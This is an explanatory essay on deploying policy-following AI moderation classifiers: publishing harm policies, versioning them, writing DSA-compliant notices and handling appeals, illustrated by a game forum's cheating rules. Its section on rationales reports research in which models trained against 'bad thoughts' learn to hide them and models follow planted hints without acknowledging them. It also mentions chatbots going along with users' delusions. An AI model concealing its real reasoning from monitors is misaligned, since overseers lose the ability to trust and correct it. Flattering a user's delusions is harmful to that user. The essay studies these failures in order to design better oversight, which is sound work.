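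Putting a page of text online costs a small deployer almost nothing, but keeping it accurate and answering questions about it takes more time. Publishing a rule also commits the deployer to it. If a forum publishes CH1, which tells members that they may ask about anti-cheat software, they will complain when the classifier blocks them. A forum with three staff may reasonably worry about this, but Article 14 applies to forums of any size, and a policy of two rules won't generate many disputes.

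Finally, a deployer can argue that its service is private and that people who dislike the rules can leave. This argument is stronger when the service publishes its rules, because people need to know them to decide whether to leave. Leaving is also hard for a member with years of posts and friends on the forum. The recitals of the Digital Services Act recognize service providers' freedom of contract, and the same passage says that providers should state the grounds on which they may restrict a service.

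### Four ways to publish

| What the deployer publishes | What users can do with it | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text | Compare a verdict with the exact wording | Hard to read, and may contain harmful examples | Low-risk subjects, such as cheating in games |
| The full text without sensitive examples | Compare a verdict with the rules and definitions | The deployer may cut too much | Most harm policies |
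| A plain summary keyed to rule numbers | Find and understand a rule quickly | May differ from the text that the classifier applies | Young or casual readers, together with a fuller text |
| Nothing, but auditors can read the text | Rely on the auditor's findings | Users can't follow the rules or argue from them | Thresholds, word lists and measures against organised abuse |

Publishing only the full text of a policy might not satisfy Article 14, because instructions for a model are rarely in plain language. A summary might, but it would meet the Principles only if it included examples of what is allowed and what isn't. Giving access only to auditors satisfies neither Article 14 nor the Principles, because even if the auditors find the policy reasonable, members still have to guess what it permits.

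The second option with a summary on top seems best for most deployers. The fourth suits the parts that describe detection. A deployer that removes an example should leave a marker, such as "example removed because it contains a slur", so that readers know where the published text differs from the original and an auditor can check whether the cut was necessary.

Wikipedia has used a mixture like this for years. Its edit filters automatically check changes to articles, and anyone can read most of the filters. Its guideline allows editors to hide a filter only when necessary, for example when a persistent abuser could learn from it how to avoid detection. Even hidden filters have a short public description. Filter managers have also hidden some filters that target ordinary vandalism, which the guideline says should be public. A deployer that lets its staff withhold parts of a policy should expect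 them to withhold too much, and should periodically review what they withhold.

### A summary for the game forum

The forum might write this summary for its help pages:

> **CH1.** You can talk about cheats, cheaters and anti-cheat software, and ask questions about them.
>
> **CH2.** You can't share a working cheat or ask the AI helper to make one.

The summary is easy to read, and its rule numbers match the classifier's, but it leaves out the definition of a cheat. In the harm policy, a cheat can be a setting as well as a program, and ways of hiding a cheat also count. A member who reads only the summary might think that only software can be a cheat and share a settings file that lets players see through fog. The classifier would correctly flag the post based on a definition the member had never seen.

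To catch this, the forum can collect a few dozen posts and prompts, including borderline ones. A volunteer then judges each one from the summary alone, a moderator judges it from the harm policy, and the classifier labels it as it would on the live forum.

| Test case | Volunteer with the summary | Moderator with the harm policy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Half the players in my match had aimbots last night." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
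| "This settings file removes the fog, link below." | Allowed | Violates CH2 | Violates CH2 |
| "Write a script that hides my aimbot from the anti-cheat software." | Unsure | Violates CH2 | Violates CH2 |
| "Why does the anti-cheat software flag innocent players?" | Allowed | Allowed | Violates CH2 |

The summary needs work where the volunteer and the moderator disagree, as in the second and third cases. The forum could add a sentence to CH2: "Settings that give an unfair advantage, and ways of hiding a cheat, count as cheats." When the moderator disagrees with the classifier, as in the last case, the summary is accurate and the classifier is wrong. A forum that compared only the volunteer's answers with the classifier's would see three problems of the same kind, and might wrongly change the summary to say that members can't ask about false alarms.

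An easier version of the test uses no volunteers. The forum runs the classifier on the same posts twice, once with the summary as its policy and once with the full text, and reviews every post where the verdict changes. Majumdar and colleagues did something similar with Bluesky's short and long rules. This method can cover thousands of posts, but the classifier may fill gaps in the summary with a definition of cheating that the summary doesn't give, so the forum should still ask a few people.

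### Version numbers for a policy that changes

If the forum edits its harm policy, a member who looks up CH2 the day after a removal may read a different rule from the one that the classifier applied. To prevent this, every verdict needs a version number and a time, and the forum has to keep every version online. A public entry might look like this:

> **Cheating policy (CH), version 14**
>
> In force: 3 March, 09:20, to 5 March, 17:45
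>
> Change: settings that give an unfair advantage now count as cheats (CH2)
>
> Classifier: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning effort

The forum should give a version number to the exact text that the classifier receives, because moderation software may add its own instructions to the deployer's file. Every change should create a new version automatically, since staff in a hurry will forget to create one. If the forum is testing two versions on live traffic, both need an entry, and the forum has to record which one the classifier used for each verdict.

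The entry names the classifier because two models can apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The models usually agreed, but Qwen3.5 labelled some posts safe that Gemma 4 labelled rude. When the researchers asked for supporting passages, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. A deployer that replaces one model with another can therefore change the result for some users without editing the policy.

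Some edits are too minor to announce. The recitals of the Digital Services Act give a change to the rules on permitted information as an example of a significant one, so adding settings to the definition of a cheat would probably qualify, while correcting a typing error would not. For edits in between, the forum can run the revised policy through gpt-oss-safeguard on last week's posts and count the verdicts the edit would reverse. OpenAI already recommends a test run before using a revised policy, to find definitions that are too broad. The number of reversed verdicts is a better guide to significance than the number of words changed, because deleting one word, such as "not", can reverse a rule.

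When staff discover a new kind of abuse, they may need to change the policy before they have time to explain the change. The forum could give them a day to publish it, as long as it records when the change took effect. Fuller counted retroactive rules, and rules that change too often for anyone to follow, among the ways a legal system fails. A forum can remove old posts under a new rule and still respect his concern about retroactivity, provided it doesn't count those posts towards a suspension.

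Policy changes can also favour users. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A prompt that a deployer blocks in the first week might be acceptable in the third. With version numbers, the deployer can find the verdicts that a looser policy would reverse, and restore posts or lift penalties without waiting for an appeal.

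### When the rule is a library of past cases

Some systems have no complete written rule to publish, because they judge new posts by comparison with old ones. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one they developed at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. A model first reduces each post to its main claim, its topic and the phrases most likely to matter. The system then searches a library of 40,000 past cases for the 16 most similar. Each past case has a label and its own similarity threshold, and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The new post gets the label with the most votes. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

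Staff change the policy by adding cases, adjusting thresholds or relabeling old cases. To test this, the researchers collected a dataset of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. A policy change, made without rewriting a prompt or retraining a model, altered the correct label for 10,000 of them.

Suppose the game forum used such a system, and nine past cases counted as votes on the member's question about false alarms. Five are labeled CH2 and four are labeled "allowed", so the forum blocks the question. The next day a moderator decides that one of the five CH2 labels was a mistake and changes it to "allowed". An identical question now passes by five votes to four, although no policy text has changed.

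Fuller tells a story about a king who decides disputes one at a time, hoping that a set of rules will emerge. After hundreds of decisions, neither the king nor his subjects can find a pattern. A library of cases is more consistent than the king, since an unchanged library gives the same post the same result. But members can't read 40,000 cases, and the forum shouldn't publish them all, because other members wrote the posts and some are harmful.

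The forum could still publish the instructions that the people labeling the cases presumably follow, since these are the nearest equivalent to a harm policy. It could add a selection of cases with their labels and the reasons that staff recorded, rewritten so that nobody can identify who wrote the posts. Majumdar and colleagues picked the posts closest to the average for each label, a method that might help with the selection. Such posts show a typical violation but not where the line is, so the forum should also include some on which its moderators disagreed.

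The forum would then number each version of the library and keep a copy of it. A useful public log would describe relabelled cases in groups, for example "12 questions about mistaken bans moved from CH2 to CH1".

A deployer that wants to be open might prefer written rules to examples of past decisions if they work equally well. Majumdar and colleagues tried giving models such examples in place of detailed rules. On a random sample of posts, the best model scored 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with rules, on a scale where 1 means it flagged every harmful post and no others. The examples made it about three times as expensive to run. Lu and colleagues found that their voting system did better than models with written instructions on their own dataset, where much of the hostility is implicit. For implicit hostility, a deployer may have to choose between accuracy and a rule it can show to users.

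Using a library doesn't exempt a deployer from Article 14. If the forum's staff can't write down even roughly what their labels mean, they can't explain them in the terms.

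## Telling a user that the policy was applied

A member who has read the whole policy still needs a notice to know that the forum applied it to a particular question. The classifier provides some of the information a good notice needs, and the forum must get the rest from its own logs and staff.

### What a notice has to contain

The Santa Clara Principles and Article 17(3) of the Digital Services Act both list the contents of a notice. The last column of the table shows where the game forum would find each item. The pipeline log records what the forum's software did with a post or question at each stage.

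| Item | Principles | Article 17(3) | Source on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content | A link, an excerpt or something else that identifies it | Part of the "facts and circumstances" | Pipeline log |
| The action | No separate item | The type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and which countries it covers | Only the forum knows |
| The rule | The specific clause | The contractual ground, or the legal ground if the content is illegal | Rule number, matched to the published text |
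| Why the content breaks the rule | The reason for the action | An explanation of why this content breaks the rule | Rationale, after a check |
| What drew attention to it | Users, software, or a legal or other outside complaint | Someone's report, or the service's own investigation | Pipeline log |
| Automation | Whether software detected the content | Whether software detected the content or played a part in the decision | Pipeline log |
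| State involvement | Which authority, unless the law forbids naming it | No separate item | Only the forum knows |
| Remedies | How to appeal, any time limits, and where to get help | Complaint system, out-of-court settlement and courts, where they apply | Only the forum knows |

The verdict doesn't fill any of these rows. A 1 means the forum may owe someone a notice, but doesn't indicate what to write in it.

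Article 17 also requires the whole statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and to let the user make effective use of the remedies. The user should have it by the date the restriction takes effect. The Principles add that a notice should be in the language of the post or of the user's settings, and that the user should still be able to read it after losing the account. A forum that bans a member should send the notice by email, because the member can no longer open the forum's inbox.

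The Principles and Article 17 have different exceptions, so a forum that follows the Principles could still breach Article 17. Under the Principles, a company may skip notices in cases such as spam, phishing and malware, as long as it lists these exceptions in its rules. Article 17 exempts only deceptive high-volume commercial content, orders from authorities, and cases where the service has no contact details for the user. Suppose a member posts a link to malware disguised as an aimbot. Under the Principles, the forum could remove the link without telling anyone. But one malicious link isn't high-volume commercial content, so Article 17 would probably still require a statement of reasons.

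### Which part of the system made the decision

With binary output, the forum can work out that a 1 means CH2, because the cheating policy contains only one rule that content can break. But it can't tell the member whether the problem was sharing a cheat, asking for one or hiding one, so a notice based on the 1 alone wouldn't give the explanation that Article 17 requires. If the policy had ten rules, the forum couldn't name the broken rule either.

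The forum could give a second model the question and the verdict of 1 and ask it to explain the verdict. The explanation might read well, but the second model didn't make the decision, and it could probably produce an equally fluent explanation for a wrong verdict. A moderator who reads the question and confirms the block is better placed to explain it, because the decision is then also the moderator's and the notice can give the moderator's reasons.

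The fullest output format in OpenAI's guide has a main category, a list of rules, a confidence level and a rationale. In the guide's example, a post compares a protected group to animals, and the classifier returns H2.f as the category and both H2.d and H2.f as the rules. A notice should name both rules, because a user who contested only one could lose the appeal on the other. The forum should probably leave out the confidence level, since a user might mistake the model's own word, such as "high", for a measured accuracy rate.

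Sometimes software blocks content without running the classifier. Suppose gpt-oss-safeguard goes offline for an hour, and the forum sets its software to block any question containing a word on the pre-filter's list until the model is back. A member asks whether aimbots have become more common this year, and the software blocks the question because it contains "aimbots". If the forum sends its usual notice about CH2, it will be false, because no person or model has compared the question with CH2. The member may waste an appeal arguing about a rule that wasn't used in the decision.

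An accurate notice would read, "Our word filter held your question because our usual check is offline. We haven't decided whether it breaks a rule." This reveals that a filter exists, which most members will have guessed, but not which words are on the list. The forum's terms would also need to allow temporary holds, or the forum would have no contractual ground to cite.

The log should therefore record what stopped the content: the pre-filter, the classifier, a moderator, or an error such as a reply from the classifier that the software couldn't read. The forum can then write a different notice for each.

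### Three notices for one question

The forum's classifier has returned CH2 for the question "Why does the anti-cheat software flag innocent players?" The simplest notice is the one the member has already seen:

> Sorry, I can't help with that.

The member can reword the question or ask it elsewhere, but they can't tell whether they broke a rule, whether the helper doesn't discuss the subject, or whether asking again could get them suspended.

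The second notice names the rule:

> We blocked your question because it broke rule CH2 of our cheating policy.

Telling a member that the policy was applied is much more useful if the forum has published the policy. The member can compare CH2 with CH1 and see that questions about anti-cheat software are allowed, which gives them good reason to think the forum made a mistake. But they don't know how anyone could have read their question as a request for a cheat, so they don't know what to say in reply, or to whom.

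The third notice includes every item in the table:

> We blocked your question "Why does the anti-cheat software flag innocent players?" (4 March, 14:12) before it reached the AI helper. You can keep using the helper, and this block doesn't count towards a suspension. Under rule CH2 of the cheating policy (version 14), you can't share a working cheat or ask the AI helper to make one, and ways of hiding a cheat count as cheats. Our software treated your question as a request for help with hiding a cheat because it asks what makes the anti-cheat software flag a player. The software found and blocked the question itself. Nobody reported it, no authority asked us to act, and no moderator has read it. If you disagree, you can use the appeal link by 4 September and add anything we should know. A moderator will read your question and reply. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body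 or to court.

Now the member can address the misunderstanding: "I want to know why honest players get banned. I'm not trying to hide anything." They also know that no person has looked at the question yet, which makes an appeal seem more worthwhile. They have six months to appeal, as the Act requires of platforms with a complaint system. A forum small enough to be exempt could set a shorter deadline and leave out the dispute settlement body.

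The third notice is a lot to read in a chat window, so the forum could show the second there and link to the third, as long as the link keeps working. It is doubtful that Article 17 covers blocked prompts, so the law may not require the third notice for them. But the forum needs the same template for removed posts, and using it for prompts as well takes little extra work.

A cheater could learn from the "Why" line that questions about what triggers the software attract attention. The forum can limit what cheaters learn by describing how it understood the question without mentioning the words or score that led to the block.

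### The complaint about YouTube's reasons

GFF's *Complaint against Google Ireland Limited* accuses Google of sending users notices that have every heading in place but tell them almost nothing. GFF, the Society for Civil Rights, is a non-profit in Berlin that complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, on behalf of a YouTube user in Dublin. The complaint draws on YouTube's moderation data from late 2024.

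GFF looked at the statements of reasons that Google submitted to the EU's public database. For removals under the hate speech policy, the field for explaining why the content broke the rule contained a general description of hate speech, with examples such as slurs and conspiracy theories. The field for the facts of the case repeated that description word for word. For breaches of the advertising policies, Google listed the kinds of information it considers when it reviews an advertisement, but not what it had found in the advertisement in question.

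GFF argues that Article 17 of the Act requires Google to explain a removal as well as cite the right clause. If Google removes a post about a dangerous product, it should name the product, for example a firearm or tobacco. If it removes a post as misinformation, it should identify the part it considers false.

The evidence comes from the database, and the messages that users received could have contained more detail. GFF answers that such a difference would break another rule, because platforms must submit their full statements to the database, leaving out only personal data. The complaint presents one side's reading of Article 17, which the regulator can reject, but that reading seems sound. If a general description of the rule counted as an explanation, the Act would not need to require both.

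Automatic rationales weaken the cost objection in the United States, and they also weaken any argument a platform might make that "reasonably possible" has to allow for millions of decisions a day. Under GFF's standard, the second notice to the forum's member would fail. The third would probably pass, but only because of its "Why" line, which the forum took from the classifier's rationale.

### Whether the rationale is the real reason

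The forum could take its explanation from either gpt-oss-safeguard's raw reasoning or the short rationale. OpenAI's model card on Hugging Face rules out showing the raw reasoning to general users, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the models that gpt-oss-safeguard is built on, explains why. OpenAI had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway, so it put no direct pressure on the reasoning of the gpt-oss models, to let developers monitor it. As a result, the reasoning may contain invented content or language that OpenAI's own safety policies wouldn't allow, so developers shouldn't show it to users without first filtering, moderating or summarising it.

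A rationale is short and easy to check for offensive language, so the forum can show it more safely. But it may not reflect what led to the verdict. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it mentions the factors that changed the model's answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the answer in the hint, very probably because of the hint. Another model then judged whether the first had acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning.

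On average, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. The rate was 84.9% for the larger gpt-oss model, on which OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, but it fell to 16.7% when the hint was about the model's own earlier answer. A moderation system could easily contain a similar hint. For example, if the forum's software tells the classifier that an earlier check flagged the question, this might sway the verdict without appearing in the explanation.

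Young also used a cruder measure, searching the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor". For the gpt-oss model, these words appeared in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, which gave them no reason to mention a professor. The result still matters for notices, because a rationale is part of the final output. A forum that keeps only the rationale could be discarding the text in which the real influence was more likely to appear.

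These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave an average of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), which used the same six kinds of hint, found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to acknowledge. None of the tests involved moderation.

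How faithfully an explanation reflects the model's reasoning may also depend on how difficult the case is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. If this holds for moderation, explanations may reveal little about how the model reached an obvious verdict and more about how it reached a difficult one.

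Two studies looked at safety classifiers directly. One of them, *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested eight ways of getting models to judge images with text and explain their verdicts. The researchers checked each claim about the image in each rationale and found that between 56% and 81% were true, depending on the method and dataset. More accurate verdicts didn't always come with more accurate explanations. One method raised accuracy on a set of harmful memes from 60.5% to 72.6%, while the share of true claims fell from 69.1% to 59.1%. Even rationales that described the image correctly could attribute the harm to the wrong thing, for example by naming the wrong target of an attack. The models were also more likely to report nonexistent harm in innocent content than to miss harm in harmful content. A user whose post was innocent could therefore receive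 a notice citing harm that isn't in the post.

The other study, *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), found that a classifier's rationale and verdict can contradict each other. The classifier may describe a serious risk and then return "safe", or explain why a request is acceptable and then block it. The researchers used other models to score whether the rationale applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from the rationale. Verdicts were less accurate where these scores were low.

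The forum could run the same two checks before sending a notice. If the rationale cites CH2 but describes something that CH1 allows, or doesn't support a block at all, a moderator should look at the case. The checks would catch some wrong verdicts as well as some bad explanations.

Whether a doubtful rationale can satisfy Article 17 depends on which requirement the forum uses it to meet. The statement must explain why the content is incompatible with the rule, and that explanation can be correct whatever happened inside the model. If a member shares a working aimbot, "You shared a program that aims for the player" is a good explanation even if the model reacted only to the word "aimbot". But the statement must also give the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", and the forum can't be sure that the rationale gets these right.

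According to the rationale, the member's question was blocked because it asked what triggers the software. The forum can test this by running the classifier on a similar question that doesn't ask for that information, such as "How do I appeal a ban from the anti-cheat software?" If the classifier returns CH1, the rationale is probably right. If it returns CH2 again, the word "anti-cheat" may be the real cause, and the forum has found a fault in its classifier or its policy. The forum could run this test automatically for bans and other serious actions, and for a sample of everything else.

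The wording of the notice also matters. "Our software treated your question as a request for help with hiding a cheat" carefully describes the output, while "You asked for help with hiding a cheat" is an accusation, which in this case is false.

### How explanations affect users

Research on Reddit suggests that explanations help, though most of it predates policy-following classifiers. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to think they would post again.

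Explanations also seem to affect what people do next. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for forums that want to send notices automatically. But this wasn't an experiment, because moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have made more effort with people who seemed likely to improve.

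If people learn from explanations, they will also learn from wrong ones. A member who is wrongly told that their question about false alarms broke CH2 may never ask about anti-cheat software again, although CH1 allows such questions. The forum would then log fewer violations and might conclude that its notices were working.

The way a chatbot refuses seems to matter a great deal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Flat refusals were unpopular, while replies that gave general information but left out actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half. A forum might reasonably prefer such replies to "Sorry, I can't help with that", but the user may not realise that anything is missing.

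### Actions the user can't see

A refusal at least shows the user that something happened. A demotion, an altered answer or a change of model may not.

Ranking a post lower is the clearest example of applying a policy without telling the user. OpenAI's guide lists downranking systems among the uses for gpt-oss-safeguard, so the classifier's verdict can go straight to the ranking software without producing any message. Article 17 explicitly covers demotion, which Vicinanza (2026), in *Counterbalancing Digital Platforms' Opinion Power*, considers a significant advance for freedom of expression because services used to demote posts without users' knowledge. She adds that an ordinary user may still find it hard to detect a demotion and prove it. Danny Mekić, for instance, learned from other people that X had hidden his account.

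The duty to give reasons doesn't apply when a post sinks only because nobody reads it, so the forum has to record why a post lost visibility. This is difficult if the forum lowers every post in proportion to the classifier's score. Nearly every post then loses at least a little visibility, even an almost certainly safe one with a score of 0.05. The forum would have to either notify almost everyone or decide that small demotions don't count. It would be simpler to let the score affect ranking only above a threshold and to send a notice each time a post crosses it.

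Notices can help people who sell cheats, because a seller who learns of a demotion can open a new account. Article 17 makes no general exception for this risk. Its exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content covers a seller who floods the forum with misleading advertisements, but not a member who posts a single link.

Altered answers are harder to deal with. A guardrail might delete a paragraph from the helper's answer, or the helper might give a vaguer answer than it otherwise would. The model wrote the text, so Article 17 probably doesn't apply. The reply looks normal, so the user may think it's complete. If someone asks how anti-cheat software works and the reply leaves out how the software detects settings files, they may conclude that it doesn't. One sentence would prevent this: "I've left out details that could help someone avoid detection." The forum can add that sentence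 automatically when the guardrail removes something, but has to rely on the helper to include it when the helper itself gives a vaguer answer.

A service can also switch to another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that detects emotionally sensitive conversations in ChatGPT and moves them to GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI considered its best model for them. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that some ChatGPT models had already gone along with users' delusions, and that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the death of a teenage boy who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

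After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT chose a model separately for each message and that any switch was temporary. He added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Turley's description covered sensitive and emotional topics in general, so someone who had read the first announcement would have expected far fewer switches.

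Many paying users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that they couldn't turn the system off and that it wasn't very clear when a switch happened. One user complained of "silent overrides". Users had made a similar complaint the month before about GPT-5's router, which chose between models for reasons unrelated to safety. Fortune (2025) reported that many felt they had lost control, and that OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for some subscribers.

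OpenAI did let users find out by asking which model was answering, but people are unlikely to ask unless they already suspect a change. The answer also gives them only the model's name, not what in their message caused the switch. To a user, a safety measure can look like a malfunction. *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, is by a subscriber who had contacted support and learned about the test but still suspected a bug.

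Neither the Principles nor Article 17 clearly requires a notice here. Both concern action against users who break a rule or post something illegal, and a person who writes about grief has done neither. One argument against explaining too much is that a message saying the software has detected emotional distress could upset the person it is meant to protect, or stop them from writing more.

A small label under the answer would avoid most of this. If the game forum moved some questions to a stricter helper, it could write "Answered by our safety model" and link to a page listing the subjects that cause a switch. The member would know the change was deliberate and could read the reason.

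## Hearing an appeal

The member has read the third notice, followed its link and explained why they asked. The explanation can change the outcome only if someone at the forum reads it alongside the original question and has the power to lift the block.

### What an appeal has to offer

The Santa Clara Principles and Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act both describe what users should get when they appeal. Article 20 applies to online platforms above the small-firm limit. It probably doesn't cover a blocked question to an AI assistant, but any forum can use it as a model.

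| | Santa Clara Principles | Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and deadline | The notice explains any time limit | Free, for at least six months after the user learns of the decision |
| New information | The reviewer considers what the user adds | The system makes it easy to send a precise, well-supported complaint |
| Reviewer | A person or panel with no part in the first decision, who knows the language and cultural context | Qualified staff supervise, and software can't decide alone |
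| Speed | The user knows the timeline and can track progress | Timely handling, and reversal of a wrong decision without undue delay |
| Result | Enough reasoning for the user to understand it | A reasoned decision, with information on outside dispute settlement and other remedies |

The Principles also recommend that companies consider a faster process for urgent cases, such as political posts during an election. Article 20 allows people who reported a post as illegal to complain if the platform leaves it up.

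Article 20 is weaker than the Principles on who reviews the complaint because it doesn't require a new reviewer. A moderator who confirmed a block could also reject the complaint about it. "Supervision" is vague too. It could mean that a moderator reads every complaint, or that a manager looks at the software's results once a week. In the *Mekić* case, the Amsterdam court's test was that someone with the power to change the decision must review it using all the relevant information. That test comes from data protection law, but a forum that meets it would probably satisfy Article 20 as well.

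To limit abuse of the complaint system, Article 23 requires a platform to stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first, assess each case individually, and explain in its terms and conditions how it decides.

### Two kinds of complaint

The member's complaint is that the classifier misread the policy. A moderator who agrees lifts the block, and the policy stays as it is.

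Suppose another member, who has the use of one hand, posts a settings file that keeps a character running without the player holding down a key. The game's rules treat automatic key presses as an unfair advantage. The harm policy counts a setting that gives an advantage the game doesn't allow as a cheat, so the classifier returns CH2. This member appeals too: "Without this I can't play at all. It doesn't help me beat anyone."

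The classifier applied the policy correctly, and the complaint is about the policy itself. The moderator may well agree with the member, but the moderator's job is to decide whether the post breaks CH2, and it does. If the moderator restores the file out of sympathy, the classifier will flag the next one, and a different moderator may uphold that block. If the moderator rejects the appeal, the forum's records will show a correct decision, so a rule could be unfair to hundreds of members and still have a reversal rate of zero.

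These two complaints are hard to separate with an older classifier, because nobody can point to the text it applied. A policy-following classifier makes the difference clear and the second complaint much easier to fix, since the forum only has to edit the text.

Article 20 deals mainly with the first kind. A platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds to consider that the content is neither illegal nor against its terms, or if the complaint indicates that the user's conduct doesn't warrant the measure. The last ground would help a member banned for a single link, because a ban may be too harsh even if the link broke CH2. Article 20 doesn't list disagreement with the terms themselves as a ground. Article 14 does require services to enforce their terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and the second member could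 cite that requirement. But it leaves the forum wide discretion over its rules on cheating.

Article 20 refers to the service's terms, so the reviewer should start from these public rules and use the harm policy to understand what the classifier did. If only the harm policy bans praise for rival games, a reviewer who checks a post praising one against that policy will uphold the block, while a reviewer who checks it against the terms will lift it.

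### A route for changing the policy

The second member needs their complaint to reach someone who can edit the policy. The appeal form could ask, "Did we misread the rule, or do you think the rule is wrong?" Many people won't know which applies, so the moderator should be able to forward a complaint even when the member ticked the wrong box. The moderator can uphold the block under CH2 and, in the same reply, tell the member that the question of one-handed controls has gone to the person who maintains the policy.

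That person should answer by a set date, and in public because a rule affects everyone. Other members may want to comment before a rule changes, because some of them will have lost matches to people with doctored settings. The forum might add a sentence to CH1: "Settings that help a player with a disability use the controls are allowed, unless they also aim for the player or reveal hidden opponents." If it keeps the rule as it is, it should publish its reasons. People who sell cheats will also complain that CH2 is too strict, and the forum can reject those complaints and publish its reasons in the same way.

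While the question is open, the forum can keep the file offline without counting the block towards a suspension. If the rule changes, the forum should also lift blocks made under the old wording, whether or not anyone appealed. Under the Santa Clara Principles, large companies should publish how many posts and accounts they restored on their own initiative after recognising a mistake. A similar count for policy changes would show members that complaints about the rules sometimes succeed.

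Meta's Oversight Board is an outside panel that can recommend changes to Meta's policies as well as rule on individual posts. A game forum doesn't need a panel, but it does need different people to decide whether a post broke the rule and what the rule should be.

### When one developer runs the service

That separation is impossible if the same person wrote the policy, runs the classifier and answers the email. Under a literal reading of the Principles, a lone developer can still hear appeals, since the classifier made the first decision. The developer may even be better placed to judge a complaint that the classifier misread the policy, because they know what the rule was meant to cover. But they might also read that intended meaning into words that don't contain it. The developer can guard against this by quoting the exact words that decide the case in the reply to the user.

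A developer who hears a complaint about their own policy would be judging their own work. To get an outside opinion, they could agree with the developer of a similar service to read each other's disputed rules, or ask a few long-standing users. They could also post the disputed wording in the ROOST community's repository, leaving out the user's prompt, and ask what others would change. The developer would still make the decision, but if they rejected the outside advice, they would have to explain why to the user.

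Small firms don't have to follow Article 20, but Article 12 has no such exemption. It requires every service under the Act to have an electronic contact point that lets users reach it directly and rapidly and that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. A developer who runs even a tiny forum therefore can't make a chatbot the only way to object to a removal.

### Keeping a record of a private question

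A moderator can't review a question that the forum has deleted. The forum can easily hide a removed public post and keep a copy. Keeping questions to an AI helper is harder because members may mention their health, their job or other people, and the forum may have promised to delete conversations after 30 days. But a platform that follows Article 20 has to accept complaints for six months.

One solution is to keep only the blocked questions, and enough of the conversation to make sense of them, in a separate store that moderators can open only if the member appeals. This works well for a policy on cheating, but less well for one on self-harm, because the blocked messages are likely to be the most private the service receives.

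Alternatively, the forum can leave the text with the member. It puts the full question in the notice, deletes its own copy, and keeps a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one letter changes the code. When the member appeals, they paste in the question, the forum calculates the code again, and a match proves that the classifier judged this text. The forum should mix a secret key into the calculation, because otherwise anyone who obtained the log could calculate codes for likely questions and look for matches. If earlier messages affected the verdict, the notice and the fingerprint must include them too.

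The log would still hold the verdict, the rule number, the policy version and the rationale. A rationale often describes the message, so a forum that deletes questions for privacy has to treat the rationale with the same care. The forum could move it into the notice as well.

The forum could handle an appeal of a single refusal without keeping the text. The member submits the question again, and a moderator decides whether the policy allows it. This gets the member an answer, although it doesn't settle whether the first verdict was wrong. But when verdicts add up to a penalty, such as a month's lockout after three CH2 verdicts, the forum has to keep all three questions, or a way to verify them, until the time for appealing the lockout has passed. The simplest rule is that a verdict stops counting against a member once the forum can no longer review it.

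### A million messages

A hypothetical example shows how many wrongful blocks an appeal system can correct. A service receives 1,000,000 messages, and 10,000 of them (1%) break its policy. The classifier correctly blocks 90% of these, or 9,000. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 990,000 messages, or 9,900. More than half of all blocks are therefore wrong, even though the classifier judges 99% of acceptable messages correctly.

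People who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, so suppose that 10% of wrongly blocked users and 2% of rightly blocked users appeal. A moderator spends four minutes on each appeal and decides correctly 90% of the time.

| | Wrongly blocked | Rightly blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 9,900 | 9,000 | 18,900 |
| Appeals | 990 | 180 | 1,170 |
| Moderator lifts the block | 891 | 18 | 909 |
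| Moderator upholds the block | 99 | 162 | 261 |
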